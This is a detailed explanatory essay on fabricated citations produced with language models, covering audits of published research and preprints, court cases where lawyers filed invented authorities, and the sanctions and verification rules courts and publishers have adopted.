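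Fabricated citations can also end up in court orders, because trial judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. In Ars Technica's *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, legal expert Browning discusses a Georgia divorce in which a trial court unwittingly adopted false citations from a lawyer's proposed order. He expects more such cases where judges have heavy workloads and rely on lawyers to draft orders.

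Appeals courts have since caught similar errors. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras*, a case with an invented authority that Charlotin attributes to both a lawyer and a judge. Charlotin also reports that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 over two false quotations. But these errors came to light because somebody appealed or complained, which many parties can't afford to do.

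False citations in judicial decisions are especially dangerous because other lawyers search those decisions for authorities. When Castel attached the invented *Varghese* opinion to his order in *Mata*, both Westlaw and Lexis imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. Within days they replaced the text with an image of the opinion. UNC Law Library explains that both services now place a notice on decisions that discuss suspected fabrications and try not to link the false citations. They have sometimes linked an invented case to the real one with the same number.

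These precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. In the three years after Castel's order, only one other court cited it, to illustrate the danger of invented cases. But the editors could label *Varghese* because Castel had already written that it was false. In its notice, Westlaw tells readers that the unverified citations "are not attributable to the Court". When a judge cites an invented case believing it to be real, the decision contains nothing to alert the editors.

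## How many fabricated references reach published research

No opposing lawyer looks up the references in a research paper, and few reviewers check that the cited works exist. Most of what we know about fabricated references in print therefore comes from audits, in which researchers look up the references after publication. Unlike a list of court decisions, an audit can estimate the rate of fabrication, because it can apply the same check to every paper in a collection, including papers nobody has complained about.

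### Subtracting the earlier error rate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities), and from PubMed Central, which holds biomedical journal articles. The researchers took a random tenth of the PubMed Central articles from 2020 to 2025.

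A program looked up each cited title in an index built from two catalogues of scholarly work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources, and repaired titles that the software had misread. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% of references that were still unmatched.

Zhao and colleagues compare the share of unmatched references with the share before language models were widely used, and attribute the excess to hallucination. They don't call any single unmatched reference fabricated, because it may be real.

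Suppose a collection gains 100,000 references a month. The search fails to find 500 of them in a typical month of 2021 and 890 in August 2025. Indexing gaps and misread titles should still account for about 500 of the 890, so an estimated 390 references, or 0.39% of that month's total, are hallucinated. This method can't identify which ones. Zhao and colleagues apply the same principle with a regression.

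The subtraction removes constant faults in the search, but not growing ones. For example, papers from 2025 cite more works from 2025 than older papers do, and the catalogues may not list all of those works yet. If that explained 100 of the 890, the right estimate would be 290. Incomplete listing probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because the Google Scholar search should find many recent works. The unmatched share was also fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose in all four collections, even though the researchers extracted the references in different ways.

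These are the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data:

| Collection | References checked, all years | Estimated hallucinated share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The SSRN figures don't fit together well. At a rate of 1.91%, 767 hallucinated references imply a total of about 40,000 references in August 2025. If SSRN's 26.8 million references were spread evenly from 2020 to August 2025, each month would have nearly ten times as many. Either SSRN had unusually few references on record for August, or one of the two estimates is off.

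Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for all of 2025. "Roughly 150,000" would be fairer, because the last four months are a projection that assumes the trend continued. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers appear to have scaled up from their one-in-ten sample.

Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, partly because they checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors counted as matched.

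A much smaller audit, checked by hand, suggests the arXiv rate is the right order of magnitude. The corrected version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 in arXiv survey papers from late 2025 and early 2026, or 0.14%. All 13 were in four of the 50 papers, so a different sample could easily have given a rate two or three times as high.

The first version of that audit, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of citations did not lead to a source. Its program read the references from PDF files and often joined an identifier to the words after it, which made valid identifiers look invented. It flagged 939 citations, and none turned out to be fabricated. An audit that reports raw failures without a baseline or a manual check can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

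### A few in many papers

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem is spread across many authors rather than caused by a few very careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central and bioRxiv show the same pattern.

SSRN fits this pattern less well. Its lightly affected group grew by 7.4 percentage points and its heavily affected group by 2.0. If every paper had 40 references, the two extra heavily affected papers in each 100 would contain at least 40 unmatched references between them, and the seven or so extra lightly affected papers would contain at most 30. Most affected papers on SSRN have only a few invented references, but the heavily affected minority may account for more of the total.

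We would expect to see a single invented reference in a long list if the author asked a chatbot to fill a gap, as Hancock did, or copied a bad reference from someone else's paper.

There is good but indirect evidence that language models caused the rise. Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate was higher where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. The correlation was 0.441, so estimated AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same relationship held for individual papers.

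The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors had by then started using AI search tools and research agents, which supply citations automatically. Slow journal publishing may also explain part of the delay, but not all of it, because the increase also appears in preprints, which go online without waiting for a journal.

### What screening removes

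arXiv's moderators, with some automated help, reject submissions that fall short of its standards. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass moderation, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. The moderators weren't checking reference lists, so this figure shows how much general screening catches by accident and not how well a reference check would work.

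Journals removed few of the remaining fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still in the published versions. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it excludes fabricated references in papers that every journal rejected. It will also be somewhat too high if some of the references counted as hallucinated are real but unindexed works, which authors have no reason to delete.

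A journal's influence was only weakly related to its rate of fabricated references. The least influential tenth of journals had the highest rate, and the most influential tenth had the lowest. Among the journals in between, the rate ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Who cites them, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing hallucinated references with others from the same field and time. The affected papers' last authors, who are often the senior researchers, had published less up to 2022: 62.1% fewer papers for those on arXiv, 73.2% fewer for SSRN and 27.4% fewer for PubMed Central. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of hallucinated references.

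This comparison doesn't show that inexperience leads people to cite invented works. Newer researchers may use chatbots more, know less of the real literature or have fewer co-authors to read the draft, and it can't separate these explanations. By 2025, researchers whose papers contained invented references had largely caught up in output, which Zhao and colleagues think may be due to language models. But someone just starting out in 2022 would normally be publishing more three years later anyway.

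The names in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match an existing researcher. The researchers they did match had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the researchers credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* quotes Brendan Cantwell, who studies higher education at Michigan State University. The editorial credited him with a paper on academic freedom that he had not written, and he said the reference was presumably "a fabricated citation".

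Models may well credit invented references to prominent scholars because those names appear so often in their training text. But users' partial recall would produce the same pattern. People are more likely to half remember a famous scholar's work, and if they include the name in their prompt, an invented reference will probably credit that scholar. Zhao and colleagues had the published references but not the prompts, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations. Part of the effect could also come from how names were matched to real researchers, since an invented "Y. Wang" may get linked to a prolific researcher of that name.

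### A twentyfold gap in biomedicine

The team that tested 26 models on missing references had earlier audited biomedical papers, reporting the results in a research letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP, their program took references from PubMed Central's open-access papers and retrieved the record for each reference's identifier. If the record didn't match the reference and filters didn't explain the difference, the program searched four databases for the title. It counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it.

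The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The figure for 2025 was one in 458, and for the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

At the end of 2025, the Lancet team was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so it was flagging roughly 0.013% of references as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same collection in August 2025 was about 20 times as high, at 0.27%.

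The most likely reason is that the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed number and left out the other 23%, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried a wrong one. Most invented references are probably among those excluded. If all of the 0.27% were there, about 1.2% of the excluded references would be fabricated, which is high but believable.

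The team also estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were truly fabricated, but Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many it had missed, so the count of 4,046 is best treated as a minimum. The growth in that count is more informative than its size, as long as publishers did not change how they attach PubMed numbers.

Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that neither audit shows who or what invented a particular reference. The Lancet team mentions paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as another possible source. It found two core co-authors of 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects that included gene editing and gut microbes. Paper mills may themselves use language models.

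### Counts from computing conferences

Researchers in computing publish much of their work at conferences, and several audits have covered these.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language processing. They considered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, because both are well catalogued. Their program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers, and they checked these by hand, stopping at the first confirmed fabrication in each paper.

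A tenth of the flagged papers, 295 in all, contained at least one confirmed hallucinated reference. The number rose from 20 papers in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), and the share was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers.

Sakai and colleagues used a wider definition than the Lancet team. They counted a reference as fabricated if no such paper existed, or if a similar paper existed but the reference got at least two details wrong, such as the authors and venue. Some of their cases are therefore altered references to real papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. The example it gives has a real title and the right venue, but every author is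 wrong. Zhao and colleagues would have counted that reference as real.

For NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, the count comes from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools. It scanned 4,841 accepted papers, and its staff judged 100 citations in 53 of them (1.1%) to be probable hallucinations. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted these by their most obvious fault:

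| Type | Number | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | Invented authors, title and publication details |
| Partial corruption | 27 | Real and invented details mixed, such as a real title with wrong authors |
| Hijacked identifier | 4 | A working identifier that leads to a different paper |
| Placeholder | 2 | Unfinished text, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname" |
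| Plausible title | 1 | A title that suits the field but belongs to no paper |

Ansari's main conclusion is that all 100 citations combined two or more kinds of deception. That follows largely from the method, because Ansari gave each citation both a primary and a secondary type. One of the types was a plausible title, which almost any competent forgery would have. The primary types are more useful, though Ansari alone assigned them. They suggest that about two-thirds of these citations were fabricated outright and that many of the others were altered references.

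There is no NeurIPS figure from an earlier year to compare with the 1.1%. That rate would not be remarkable by itself, since up to 0.98% of papers a year at the conferences Xu and colleagues audited had an invalid reference even before 2025. Bienz and colleagues provide a better comparison, between 2021 and 2025 at four high-performance computing conferences. They found no "mysterious" citations in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7%), although the 38 include real papers with rephrased titles. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers disclosed using it for citations.

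An arXiv paper has about 30 references, so the estimated rate of 0.39% means about one invented reference for every eight or nine papers. If affected papers have about two each, as at NeurIPS, roughly 6% of arXiv papers are affected. The conference audits found invented references in 1.1% to 3.7% of papers. Those figures should be lower, because a person had to confirm each case and some audits skipped many references. The true share for computing papers in 2025 may well lie between the audit figures and 6%.

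### When later papers repeat an invented reference

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, never wrote "Education Governance and Datafication", an article credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva. By 2025 it had 43 citations in Google Scholar, according to *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025). Williamson traced the citations in a blog post and found a growing number of papers treating the article as a real source, according to Digital Humanities Now's summary of the post, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026).

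Models can produce the same fabricated reference repeatedly. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* describes a study that concluded this reference is a predictable combination of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Some of the citations in the 43 papers may therefore have come separately from a chatbot instead of being copied from an earlier paper.

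Copying alone can spread a false reference. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) describes one that the publisher Elsevier made up to illustrate its preferred format. By 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the made-up reference had more than 500 citations.

Either way, repetition makes the reference harder to catch. Someone who looks up "Education Governance and Datafication" in Google Scholar finds an entry with dozens of citations, which seems to confirm that the work exists. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title, so they would probably have accepted this one. They also found that a growing share of references match no real publication but already have a Google Scholar entry because other papers cite them.

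In the Lancet audit, 18 of the 30 references checked in one paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, some of the invented works have already been cited in other articles and appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to decide on treatment.

### Requests for things that don't exist

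Librarians often discover a fabricated reference when a reader asks for a copy. In Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026), a librarian named Waite describes helping a colleague who couldn't find two references from an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. Waite looked up the cited journal issues and found different articles in them. She then searched for all 14 of the article's references and found that 12 did not exist.

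Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots generate about 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About*. These questions are often about invented sources, and Falls suggests that people don't always believe a librarian who tells them that a record doesn't exist. Such requests take up staff time, just as invented cases do in court. The 15% figure is one person's estimate for one library.

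The problem is worse for archives, because much of what they hold has never been catalogued online, so a reader can't easily confirm that a document doesn't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Important notice* warns that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. It also says that chatbots always produce an answer, which is too strong, since some models do decline.

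### Official reports

Fabricated references have also turned up in work that governments publish or pay for. Ansari reports that Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund A$98,000 after readers found fabricated citations in a report it wrote for the government. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report also needed correcting after publication.

When the Lancet audit ended, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the papers it found with fabricated references, according to the University of Eastern Finland. Some publishers may not have known about the references, since many came to light only through the audit.

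## Sanctions and verification rules, and whether they deter

Courts have acted against fabricated citations much more forcefully than publishers have. At first, American judges mostly imposed fines of $5,000 or less. By 2026 some were suspending lawyers, removing them from cases or giving judgment against their clients. Most of these penalties rest on duties lawyers had long before they used chatbots for research.

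### The duties lawyers already had

Rule 11 requires anyone who signs a federal court filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* in February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla, quoting the appeals court in *Park v. Kim*, wrote that this inquiry includes, at a minimum, reading the cases cited. Any sanction under the rule must be "limited to what suffices to deter repetition" by the signer or by others in a similar position, so a judge has to estimate what sanction will be enough, usually without data.

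Judges disagree about whether carelessness alone breaks the rule when the court raises the matter itself. Failla wrote that the court must then find subjective bad faith, which can include deliberately avoiding the truth. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the Northern District of Alabama wrote that federal courts in her region instead ask whether the conduct was "akin to contempt", which she did not think required subjective bad faith.

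The American Bar Association applied its model rules of conduct to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). Most states have adopted those rules in some form. The *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), kept by the legal AI vendor Vaquill AI, summarises the opinion. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks or get help from someone who does. The duty of candour requires them to review the output carefully enough to avoid making false statements to the court. Managers must set policies and supervise their staff.

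English lawyers have similar duties. Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, told them to check research done with AI against authoritative sources, such as the official Law Reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. Her judgment also covered *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, another case involving false citations. Barristers must not recklessly mislead a court, and solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them. Sharp also gave responsibility to the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers. If their colleagues file false citations, the court may ask what those leaders did to prevent it.

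### Whether a rule about AI adds anything

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. It decided against the new rule and published a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) still thought the existing rules "well equipped" for these cases, although she also wrote that the problem was getting worse.

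*Johnson v. Dunn* provides the best argument for the other side, because Judge Manasco found that none of the usual rules clearly applied. The false citations were in two motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, and Rule 11 does not cover such motions. Alabama's rule on candour forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements, but these lawyers did not know the citations were false. Manasco therefore relied on the court's inherent power to discipline lawyers, which requires bad faith or its equivalent. She found the lawyers reckless enough to meet that standard, but a somewhat less careless lawyer might have escaped a penalty.

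Florida has since adopted a rule without those gaps. From 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a document filed in the state's courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) applies this to lawyers and to people without a lawyer. Another part of the rule requires only that statements be true to the best of the signer's knowledge, but the new part has no such qualification, so a signer who honestly believes a nonexistent case is real still breaks it. Possible sanctions include a reprimand, costs, contempt and dismissal of the case.

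A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" to see such an obvious duty written down. A signed statement that the cited cases exist adds little to an ordinary brief by a lawyer. It could add more for self-represented litigants if they read it before signing, because they may never have heard of a duty of inquiry but can understand the statement.

The Florida wording is less clear about misused authorities. Elrod listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in the *Fletcher* brief, but no invented case. A Florida judge could reasonably say that an authority with an invented quotation is not "accurately cited". It is harder to say that of a real case when the citation is correct but the brief misdescribes the holding.

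### Disclosure and certification

Florida's rule also removed requirements. Several of the state's trial court circuits had issued differing orders that required people to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate. The state supreme court replaced these orders with the single representation about authorities and barred local courts from imposing their own requirements, so filers in those circuits no longer have to say whether they used AI.

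Disclosing AI use could help a judge decide which filings to check first. But disclosure depends on the signer knowing whether AI was used, and in *Lacey* and *Johnson v. Dunn* the lawyers who put the documents together didn't know that a colleague had used it. They could have certified in good faith that they had not used AI. They would have caught the fabricated citations if they had carried out a duty to confirm that each case exists.

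England may take a similar approach. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, decided in January 2025 to set up a working group on whether lawyers need new rules for preparing court documents with AI. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, the group's interim proposals would not require lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments and statements of case that name a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare a witness statement for trial, though the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) exempts uses such as transcription and spell checking.

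This distinction makes sense because a judge can look up a case but not what a witness remembers. The proposals are for consultation, and the duties in *Ayinde* apply regardless of the outcome. The working group was asked to consider only legal representatives, so its proposals do not cover people who represent themselves.

Some courts impose conditions on lawyers who have already filed false citations. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, an immigration case, the Ninth Circuit ordered a firm to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years, according to Vaquill AI. The Alabama Supreme Court barred a Mobile lawyer, W. Perry Hall, from filing anything else there without another lawyer's signature, according to WFTV, and ordered him to pay $17,200. Unlike a fine, these conditions require a check on each new filing. But a second signature helps only if the second lawyer reads the cited cases, and in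 *Withers* the local lawyers on both sides had signed without reading them.

### From a $2,000 fine to a lost case

The entry for *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, the fourth case in this table, relies mainly on long extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$55K Sanctions Related in Part to AI-Hallucination-Filled Court Filings* (2026).

| Case | False material | Lawyer's response | Main penalty |
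|---|---|---|---|
| *Gauthier v. Goodyear*, November 2024 | Two nonexistent cases; false quotations from six real ones | No correction until the court demanded an explanation | $2,000 and a course on AI |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Five false citations | Admitted it within days | Removal from the case, public reprimand, referral to the state bar |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | 16 invented quotations; five other serious misstatements | Evasive | $2,500 |
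| *Heimkes*, March 2026 | Nonexistent cases and misstated law | Never dealt with all of the court's concerns | $55,597 in fees; recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent |
| *Flycatcher*, February 2026 | At least 14 nonexistent cases, and false quotations, over three filings | Repeated the error and kept changing the explanation | Judgment against the client |

The fine in *Gauthier* is typical of the early ones. The lawyer had drafted a response with Claude and did nothing when the other side pointed out the false citations.

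In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Matthew Reeves, a partner at the large firm Butler Snow, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two routine points about discovery. William Cranford, who filed the motions, didn't normally check citations that his supervisors added. William Lunsford, who led the group, let his name go on both motions but read only one and verified nothing. Judge Manasco listed earlier fines of between $500 and $5,000 and wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She did not fine the three men, but required them to give her order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every case they were handling.

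In *Fletcher*, a trial court had sanctioned Heather Hersh's colleague for suing without investigating the client's claims, and Hersh signed the reply brief in his appeal against the sanctions. When the Fifth Circuit asked about the brief's false quotations, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges searched the free legal databases she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when asked directly, and said it had merely helped her organise the text. Elrod did not believe this, and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty.

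The $55,597 in *Heimkes* paid for 218.9 hours that the opposing side spent dealing with Franklin Hollis Eaton's misstatements of law, at an average of about $254 an hour. Judge Terry Moorer accepted the figure partly because the court had spent a similar amount of time on them. The recommendation to find Eaton incompetent was also based on his failing to ask properly for a jury, coming to trial unprepared, and taking about 12 days over a part of the case he had expected to finish in two. It would therefore be misleading to cite the order as the typical penalty for fabricated citations. Fox News' *Federal judge fines, reprimands lawyer who used AI to draft court filings* reports that Moorer fined another Alabama lawyer $5,000 and reprimanded him in an earlier case.

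In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of the defendants. A lawyer for another defendant warned him about the false citations in his first brief, and Feldman asked that lawyer to check the replacement. When Judge Failla demanded an explanation, he sent one that quoted an article about the *Mata* decision as if it were the decision itself. Before the hearing, he submitted a third document that cited another nonexistent case. He told the judge that he had put his citations through three rounds of AI review.

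Failla weighed five factors before ending the case: bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern, whether Feldman had corrected the errors, and whether he was likely to do it again. All five counted against him. Failla entered a default judgment against Affable without ruling on the merits of its defence, and left the damages for later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the company's remedy now is presumably to sue its lawyer for malpractice.

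### What makes a penalty heavier

Sharp listed the factors that an English court should consider, including how the false material came before the court, whether the lawyer gave a prompt and truthful explanation, the expense it caused other people, and how it affected the case. A public rebuke will rarely be enough alone, and a court will probably refer the lawyer to the regulator. Contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true, so negligence is not enough. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the High Court decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers who had cited fictitious cases.

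American judges mention much the same factors but weigh them very differently. The lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* had five false citations and confessed quickly, yet they were removed from the case and referred to their state bar. Hersh had more than four times as many errors, misled an appeals court about them, and paid $2,500. Both judges said they were applying settled principles. *Reasonable or Overreach?*, published by EDRM, an organisation for e-discovery professionals, describes *Johnson v. Dunn* as an escalation and calls for proportionate and consistent sanctions. The two cases support its call for consistency, whichever penalty was right.

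Judges stress concealment more than any other factor. At oral argument in *Lnu*, according to Vaquill AI, one lawyer repeatedly denied any use of AI before conceding that it might have happened. The Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, citing their lack of candour. Candour helps, but not always much. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit credited a court-appointed lawyer with a prompt and honest answer, but still denied him payment for the appeal and removed him from it.

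Lawyers who refuse to answer a court's questions about false citations can face larger penalties than the citations alone would have brought. The lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* declined to answer the Sixth Circuit's questions and called its order void. The court imposed a $15,000 penalty on each of them and made them pay the other side's legal fees, which came to more than $30,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

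The repeated use of fake citations after a warning explains the default judgment in *Flycatcher* better than the number of fake cases does. Failla called this pattern a significant reason for the judgment.

Judges tend to hold back out of concern for the client. Moorer could have dismissed *Heimkes* earlier over Eaton's conduct but did not want to punish Eaton's clients. Manasco removed the lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* only after considering whether this would hurt their client, for whom the Alabama Attorney General had other lawyers ready. Failla relied instead on an older Supreme Court rule that clients are bound by what their lawyers do. That rule is harsh when the client had no way of knowing about the fabricated citations.

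Butler Snow argued for leniency because real cases supported the points for which Reeves had cited invented ones. Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and added that leniency on this ground would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations. She was right to refuse it if, as the explanations in *Lacey* suggest, people are least likely to check a citation that confirms what they expect.

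A firm's warnings to its lawyers can protect the firm and count against a lawyer who ignores them. Butler Snow told its lawyers in June 2023 to get permission before using AI for research and to check everything it produced. Manasco therefore released the firm and treated Reeves's disregard of the policy as a sign of extreme recklessness. In a case involving the Chicago Housing Authority, by contrast, an Illinois court ordered the law firm to pay $49,500 and a lawyer $10,000, according to UIC Law Library.

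### People without lawyers

Rule 11 and the Florida rule apply equally to people who represent themselves, but many of the penalties don't. A court can't suspend them from practice or refer them to a bar association, and removing them from the case would end their part in it. That leaves warning them, ordering them to pay money, or striking out a document or claim.

Many self-represented litigants who file fabricated citations get a warning, as in *Mendez* and *Lowrey*, but some have to pay. Elrod cites *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services*, in which a Mississippi federal court made the litigant cover the costs that the citations had caused Amazon.

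Leniency is fair to someone who had no legal database and may not have known that chatbots invent cases. It also means that the strictest sanctions miss the group whose filings led to about 60% of the known US decisions. Even a heavy penalty would probably do little to deter people who are in court only once and don't read sanctions orders. A clear warning on the form they sign, or free help looking up cases, seems more promising, though that too needs testing.

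### Journals and conferences

A journal can correct or retract a paper, but it can't fine the author or demand an explanation under oath. A conference or preprint server can refuse an author's later submissions. Corrections, retractions and refusals could matter a great deal to a researcher, but only if somebody imposes them. When the Lancet audit ended, publishers had not acted on 98.4% of the papers in which it had found false references. If they never do, an author whose false reference had already been found would face less than a 2% chance of any consequence.

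Retraction also isn't right for every case. A paper with one or two fabricated references may still have sound results, and a correction would fix the record without withdrawing them. The case for retraction is stronger for the urinary surgery paper, because most of its checked references were fabricated and readers have good reason to doubt the rest of it.

Requirements to disclose AI use did not help find the "mysterious" citations at the conferences that Bienz and colleagues audited, because no author disclosed using AI for citations. Those who included these citations may have broken the rule, or they may have copied bad references from elsewhere.

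### Whether the penalties deter anyone

Manasco inferred from the number of cases that fines had failed. The Sixth Circuit reached the same conclusion in *Whiting*, writing that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The inference is weaker than it sounds because AI use and detection rose at the same time. If AI use tripled, courts became twice as likely to notice a false citation, and sanctions halved the share of AI-assisted filings containing one, the number of decisions would still triple.

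New cases appear to have fallen during 2026, after the heavier penalties began, but this doesn't prove that the penalties deter. Better models or delays in finding decisions could also explain the fall.

The severe and well-publicised order in *Johnson v. Dunn* didn't stop the problem even in Manasco's own court, the Northern District of Alabama. In early 2026 the lawyer Edward May put fabricated quotations in a filing there, according to *State National Insurance Company v. Treadwell* (2026). Four days after the *Treadwell* order, in *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, another judge in the district suspended a lawyer from practising there for three months over fabricated citations. That lawyer and his firm also had to pay more than $47,000. These two cases don't show whether *Johnson v. Dunn* deterred other lawyers, because we don't know how many cases there would have been without it.

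Some sanctioned lawyers offend again. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, the court fined a lawyer and his firm $3,000 in July 2025 over nearly thirty defective citations, and another $5,000 in May 2026 over a new one. A judge in another case had sanctioned Hersh for recklessness a few months before she filed the *Fletcher* brief. The judge imposed no fine, trusting that Hersh had learned her lesson, and Hersh swore that her firm had taken steps to improve.

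These examples can't show how often sanctioned lawyers reoffend. A lawyer who files only accurate briefs after a sanction doesn't appear in another order, and judges and opponents probably check a sanctioned lawyer's next brief more closely. Even the lawyer in Pfefferkorn's data with four cases in 30 days may have filed all four documents before any court imposed a penalty.

Manasco wanted sanctions that make careless AI use "unprofitable", but small fines may not do that. Suppose checking a brief costs $1,000 of a lawyer's time, an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a false citation, and a court catches and penalizes half of those. Skipping the check then brings a 10% chance of a penalty. A $2,500 fine costs $250 on average, so the lawyer saves money by not checking. Checking is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $10,000, or $5,000 if courts catch every false citation. Better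 detection can therefore allow lighter penalties, which are less likely to ruin a client's case.

The calculation leaves out damage to a lawyer's reputation, which may well matter more than the fine. It also assumes that the lawyer weighs the risk. Cranford didn't know that the citations came from ChatGPT, and most of the lawyers in *Lacey* thought someone else had checked. Penalties can influence such lawyers only by changing routines, for example if they lead firms to have a named person check every filing. Butler Snow promised such a procedure after the court's order.

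Penalties might also change which errors lawyers make. Elrod wrote that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. If lawyers who fear sanctions confirm that a case exists but don't read it, fabricated citations will become less common without any drop in misused authorities, which are harder to catch.

### How to find out

To test deterrence properly, researchers would look up every authority cited in a random sample of filings rather than count judges' decisions, because those counts also depend on how closely courts check citations.

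Florida is a good place to test a rule's effect, because researchers could sample filings from before and after 15 June 2026, both there and in a similar state that did not change its rules. Suppose the share of filings citing a nonexistent authority rose from 2.0% to 2.4% in Florida and from 2.0% to 3.6% in the other state. The best estimate would be that Florida's rule had prevented a rise of 1.2 percentage points, even though the rule would look harmful if researchers compared only Florida's filings before and after the change.

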